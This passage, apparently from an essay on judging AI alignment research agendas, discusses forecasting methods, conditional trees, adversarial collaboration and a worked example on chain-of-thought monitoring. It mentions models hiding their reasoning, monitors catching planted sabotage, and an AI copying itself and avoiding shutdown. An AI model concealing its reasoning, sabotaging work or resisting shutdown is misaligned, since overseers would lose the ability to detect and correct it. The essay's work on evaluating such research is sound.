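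Interpretability is also only one, atypical agenda. It left an unusually good record because many people found it exciting, whereas an agenda that failed early may have left no scenarios to check. Picking it in hindsight also makes it easy to notice the predictions that fit. Murphy and Nanda put forward more than two dozen scenarios and reasons between them, so a few would probably resemble later events even if neither had any foresight. The most important question is whether these tools will help with systems far more capable than today's, and it is still open. The 2022 hopes for reliable detection will look badly mistaken if a future model hides its plans successfully, though Murphy's seventh scenario may seem prescient if a descendant of the Claude Sonnet 4.5 technique exposes such a model in time.

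## How could scenario assessments of agendas be made more reliable, and tested?

Murphy's scenarios for interpretability had no dates or probabilities, so a funder who read them in 2022 couldn't easily tell two years later whether the research was on course. Several proposals address this by linking scenarios about the distant future to events that people can check soon.

### Joining scenarios to forecasts

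In 2020 Scoblic and Tetlock suggested attaching a cluster of short-term forecasting questions to each scenario. Every question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which means someone who could see the future could answer it without asking for clarification. "Will monitoring work?" fails because a clairvoyant would have to ask which monitor, on which model, and what counts as working.

One example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050. Signs of the "Triumphant China" scenario would include Chinese control of a particular Taiwanese-held island at the end of 2020 and economic growth above 10% in 2023. Neither event alone would be strong evidence for the scenario. But if forecasters raise their probabilities for the whole cluster of signs, a government can start to adjust before any of them occurs.

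The questions have to be short-term because even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing three to five years ahead. Questions that look two years ahead are probably manageable. Paal's *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision-making* describes a Norwegian defence tournament whose 240 questions looked an average of 521 days ahead. Its best forecasters did much better than defence researchers with access to classified information.

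Integrated strategic forecasting, which researchers at RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus published in 2026, turns the idea into a procedure:

1. The team agrees on the issue, the deadline and who will use the results.
2. It writes scenarios in the usual way and breaks them down into drivers and signals.
3. It turns the signals into questions that someone can resolve, and keeps those with the highest value of information, or how much the answer should change people's minds about the larger issue.
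4. Forecasters answer the questions. The team feeds their probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios, and reconsiders a scenario when events contradict one of its assumptions.
5. The team briefs the decision-makers and repeats the work in time for the next planning round.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022), an earlier version of the method, defines a driver as something that directly influences the issue, and a signal as a metric or event that shows how the driver is changing. For chain-of-thought monitoring, one driver is how much of a model's reasoning appears in its text. A signal might be how often a monitor catches planted sabotage.

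No trial seems to have shown that this procedure improves decisions. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, which developed it, has closed, but left an archive of about 200,000 forecasts and 298 scored questions. Researchers can use the archive to check how accurate the crowd was, but not whether the forecasts improved anyone's decisions. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers essentially ignored the forecasts from a US intelligence tournament.

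A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, argues that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting with few results to show for it. In the comments, Eva Vivalt, who works on a platform for predicting social science results, said she knew of no randomised trials but was running one. Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that forecasts had informed some very important decisions. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this because, he said, much of the evidence is confidential.

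Some critics object to using probabilities at all. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) replies to six commentaries, several of which doubt that anyone can put numbers on deep uncertainty. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates an alternative with a die that has a star on one side and possibly on three others. The probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6, and an honest assessor might report both figures. A funder can often act on such a range. In the earlier example, agenda A was better whenever the probability of the sudden speed-up was above 17.5%, so a funder given a range of 20% to 60% could choose A.

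### Conditional trees

Forecasting platforms have many questions about AI, but a funder needs ones whose answers would change a decision. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, tested a way to find such questions. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, named earlier events that would change that probability, and estimated the new probability if each event happened. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their own view of the extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

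McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by the fraction of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. Information theory measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p by its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Suppose the answer will be yes with probability c, and the forecaster would then move from p to p₁, or to p₀ if the answer is no. The fraction removed is:

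1 − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p)

A question scores well only if its answer is in real doubt and would change the forecaster's mind.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. This is encouraging, but it depends on very quick judgements by eight people, and the platforms hadn't chosen their questions for this purpose. Also, the score measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, not whether the change would bring them closer to the truth. Someone with a mistaken theory of AI may find a question very informative because of the mistake.

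The method is also a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future, and perhaps using language models for part of the job.

### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

A tree of this kind can also show where two people disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests taking another person's breakdown of a problem and putting in one's own probabilities. If a critic of monitoring did this with a supporter's chain of steps, the two might find that they disagree only about whether companies will pay for monitoring.

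*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week project in 2023 in which 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI tried to find out why they disagreed. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all of the concerned participants were experts. Both groups read background material, argued online and in video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates of the risk.

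The participants' views moved very little. The median sceptic's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Some of that fall had causes outside the project, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention AI risk was getting after the release of GPT-4. Lack of effort doesn't explain the small change well, because the median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and each group could summarise the other's arguments accurately.

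One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow a typical gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The institute's summary, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, observes that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

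The cruxes that mattered most to the concerned group were often about alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. A successful test of monitoring would therefore reassure the concerned group but might mean little to the sceptics. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. On those dates, an agenda that needs thirty years would finish too late for the concerned group and very early for the sceptics.

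Adversarial collaboration may be useful even when it doesn't change minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had worked with their opponents on joint studies. The scholars rarely gave up their original theories, but they often came away with a fuller understanding of the problem, and most thought the research was of high quality. All 29 came from projects that had finished or nearly finished, so the results probably make the method look better than it is. Still, if a supporter and a critic of monitoring agree on a fair test of it, that helps a funder even if neither changes their mind.

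### Signposts and conditions for giving up

A signpost is an observable event, named in advance, that would show which scenario is coming about. US intelligence agencies have used something similar since the early 1960s, when they listed actions such as large troop manoeuvres that might precede a Soviet attack. Scoblic and Tetlock point out that people who have imagined a scenario tend to see signs of it everywhere, and that experts are often bad at telling which current events matter. In a study of nearly two million US diplomatic cables from the 1970s, diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of the events they reported. Precise questions reduce the first problem because they fix what counts as a sign before anyone looks for one.

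Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if an AI can complete a several-week software project on its own. They also warn that leading AI benchmarks often saturate within two years. A signpost tied to a single benchmark may therefore be useless by the time planners check it.

An abandonment condition commits a team to stopping or cutting the work if a signpost fails. Google DeepMind's interpretability team did something close to this when it gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after its prediction about them mostly failed. The team hadn't promised to do so, but the failed prediction made the decision easier to defend.

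Nobody appears to have tested whether such commitments lead to better research, and a badly chosen one could end good work. Suppose an agenda has three independent signposts. Each has a 20% chance of failing if the agenda is sound and a 70% chance if it is hopeless. A funder who stops after one failure abandons 97% of hopeless agendas but also 49% of sound ones. Waiting for two failures lowers these figures to 78% and 10%. The second rule is better unless continuing to fund a hopeless agenda is very expensive.

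### Three questions about chain-of-thought monitoring

These ideas are easiest to judge on a real theory of impact. Take the scenario in which models stop writing down the reasoning that matters. Its main drivers are how readable the reasoning is, whether companies will pay to monitor it, and whether other safeguards would catch the same problems. One question for each, all closing on 30 November 2028, might be:

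1. Will an evaluator that no AI company owns publish a test on the highest-priced general model that Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI sold on 1 June 2028, in which a monitor that reads only the model's reasoning catches at least 80% of sabotage attempts and flags no more than 1% of harmless tasks?
2. Will at least two of those companies state publicly that, for six months in a row, a monitor read the reasoning of all their internal coding agents and could block an action before it took effect?
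3. Will a developer or outside evaluator publish a security incident from ordinary use that a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught and a monitor that saw only its actions missed?

Suppose an assessor gives monitoring an 8% chance of preventing a disaster. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

| Question | Chance of yes | Estimate after yes | Estimate after no | Uncertainty removed |
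|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable reasoning | 40% | 15% | 3.3% | 8% |
| 2. Adoption | 50% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 3. Added protection | 10% | 20% | 6.7% | 3% |

A yes to the third question would change the estimate most, but it is unlikely. The first question is more useful overall, but its answer will also be no if nobody runs the test, so a funder who wants to learn from it should pay an evaluator to run the test.

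A supporter and a critic could fill in the same row. Suppose the supporter starts at 20% and would move to 25% after a yes or 12.5% after a no, while the critic starts at 2% and would move to 5% or 0.7%. A yes would make both more hopeful but widen the gap between them from 18 points to 20, while a no would narrow it to about 12. They can therefore see before the test that a result favorable to monitoring won't bring their estimates closer.

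The funder could then commit to ending grants for new monitoring methods if someone runs the test, the monitor fails it, and the second question also resolves as no. The third question shouldn't count towards this decision, because the assessor expects a no anyway. Some of the money could move to tools that read a model's internal activity, which become more valuable when its written reasoning stops being informative.

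### Writers with nothing to gain

Reliability still depends on who writes the scenarios. An agenda's supporters are likely to overestimate its benefits, so a funder might ask people with no stake in it to write them. Outsiders may miss technical points, but supporters could submit written corrections of factual errors, and the funder could keep both versions to check whether the corrections changed anything else.

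*Polyscene* (2026) describes a program that takes a set of possible events and writes a scenario for every combination it can reach within its budget. It could include awkward combinations that workshop participants would drop, such as heavy monitoring alongside frequent concealment. But someone still has to choose the events, and if a supporter of the agenda leaves out "the company ignores the warnings", none of the scenarios will include it.

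A neutral assessor can also pick up bias from the sources it reads. When the forecasting company FutureSearch compared its own AI forecaster with Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude treated an evaluation of a campaign group as independent, although a disclaimer at the top disclosed an overlap between its authors and the group's staff. FutureSearch sells the competing forecaster, so it had an interest in reporting this.

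### Base rates and predictions of success

Good forecasters often start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, and then adjust for what is unusual about the case. There seems to be no base rate for alignment agendas, but someone could estimate one by taking every agenda in an early edition of Arb Research's yearly reviews and counting how many had produced a method that a developer was using three years later. Using an old list would help include agendas that came to nothing and that people have since forgotten.

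If 6 out of 40 had succeeded, the base rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 29%. That is imprecise, but it would still be a useful check on a supporter who claims 70%. The rate would measure only adoption, and the next 40 agendas may have to work on very different models.

Predicting which projects will do better than the base rate is a separate problem for reviewers. Paal notes that expert judgements in fields including philanthropy vary a lot, even on identical cases. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* may eventually provide some direct evidence about AI safety. In 2026 the company used its AI forecaster on 18 proposals, each at three funding levels. It asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outside body would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work.

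For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI systems, success meant that two leading developers or government institutes would document using its tools in official evaluations. The forecast chance of success was 21% with no donation from the funder and 31% with the full $1.96 million. For Timaeus, another research group, the chance was 46% without the donation and 49% with it. By these estimates, Timaeus was more likely to succeed, but a donation would raise its chances less. The forecasts aren't fully comparable, because each project had its own definition of success.

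FutureSearch also had Claude Code assess three of the proposals. Claude estimated their chances of success without a donation at 25%, 55% and 28%, while FutureSearch's forecaster estimated 21%, 39% and 11%. Both rated the second proposal most likely to succeed, but they disagreed about which came next. Nobody will know which was more accurate until the end of 2028, and three proposals are far too few to measure how repeatable such assessments are.

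### The missing test

Measuring repeatability properly would take many teams and many agendas. It would also need a comparison with teams that don't use scenarios, since disagreement between teams might come from the difficulty of the subject rather than from the scenarios. Isch and colleagues cite studies in which researchers analysed the same data without scenarios and still reached different conclusions.

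One test would have 24 teams each assess the same 20 agendas. They would get identical documents, spend two hours on each agenda, as Arb Research did, and score its value from 0 to 20 without talking to other teams, which would take each team about a week. The organisers would randomly assign eight teams to write their own scenarios, eight to use a set the organisers supply, and eight to work without scenarios. If teams with the same scenarios agree much more than teams that wrote their own, the choice of scenario is causing much of the disagreement. If teams without scenarios agree as much as teams with them, scenarios aren't making the verdicts more repeatable.

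Within each group, repeatability is:

R = variance between agendas / (variance between agendas + variance between teams)

The variance between agendas is how much their scores would differ after averaging over a very large number of teams. The variance between teams is how much teams' scores differ for the same agenda. If these are 4 and 12, R is 4/16, or 0.25, so three-quarters of the variation in scores comes from which team did the scoring. Averaging the scores of six independent teams divides the variance between teams by six, which raises R to 4/(4 + 2), or 0.67. It would take twelve teams to reach 0.8.

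A funder can use R to decide how seriously to take a high score. Suppose the average agenda gets 10 and one team gives a particular agenda 16. With an R of 0.25, the best guess at the average score from a very large number of teams is 10 + 0.25 × 6, or 11.5, so the funder should discount most of the 6-point difference when deciding on a grant. If six teams gave the agenda an average of 16, the best guess would be 14.

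### What agreement would leave open

Even an R of 1 wouldn't show that the verdicts were valid. Suppose only 1 of the 4 units of variance between agendas comes from real differences in value, and the other 3 come from opinions every team took from the same popular scenarios. These opinions affect an agenda's score for every team, just as real value would, so R is still 0.25 for one team and 0.67 for six. The correlation between the six-team average and real value is √(1/6), or about 0.41. With an unlimited number of teams, R would reach 1, but the correlation would reach only 0.5.

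To learn about validity, the organisers would need outcomes that arrive soon enough to check. Each team could also give probabilities for several steps in an agenda's theory of impact:

- Research result: the technique works on a model released after the assessment, in a test run by people who didn't invent it.
- Adoption: an outside developer or government body takes a costly action that depends on the work.
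- Changed behaviour: when a developer switches the safeguard on for a random half of its AI agents, those agents take fewer harmful actions.
- Harm avoided: the safeguard stops a real incident that the developer's other safeguards missed.

After two years, the organisers could score the probabilities and check whether the teams with scenarios had forecast more accurately than those without. They should compare agendas with similar timescales, because a mathematical theory of agents might have produced no results by then and still be worth funding. Success at these steps is also only indirect evidence of an agenda's value. For example, a monitor that stops today's coding agents from cheating may fail on a system that understands how the monitor works.

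Funders could also use lotteries to learn how much difference their money makes. If ten proposals look equally good and a funder can afford five, it could choose five at random, and the other five would form the comparison group that alignment research usually lacks. With ten proposals, a funder could detect only a very large effect, so several funders would have to pool their results.

Some judgements can't be checked against outcomes for decades, such as whether an agenda lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. For these, *Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring, in which skilled forecasters try to predict each other's judgements. This gives them a reason to think carefully without a known outcome, but a forecaster who shares everyone else's mistake will still score well.
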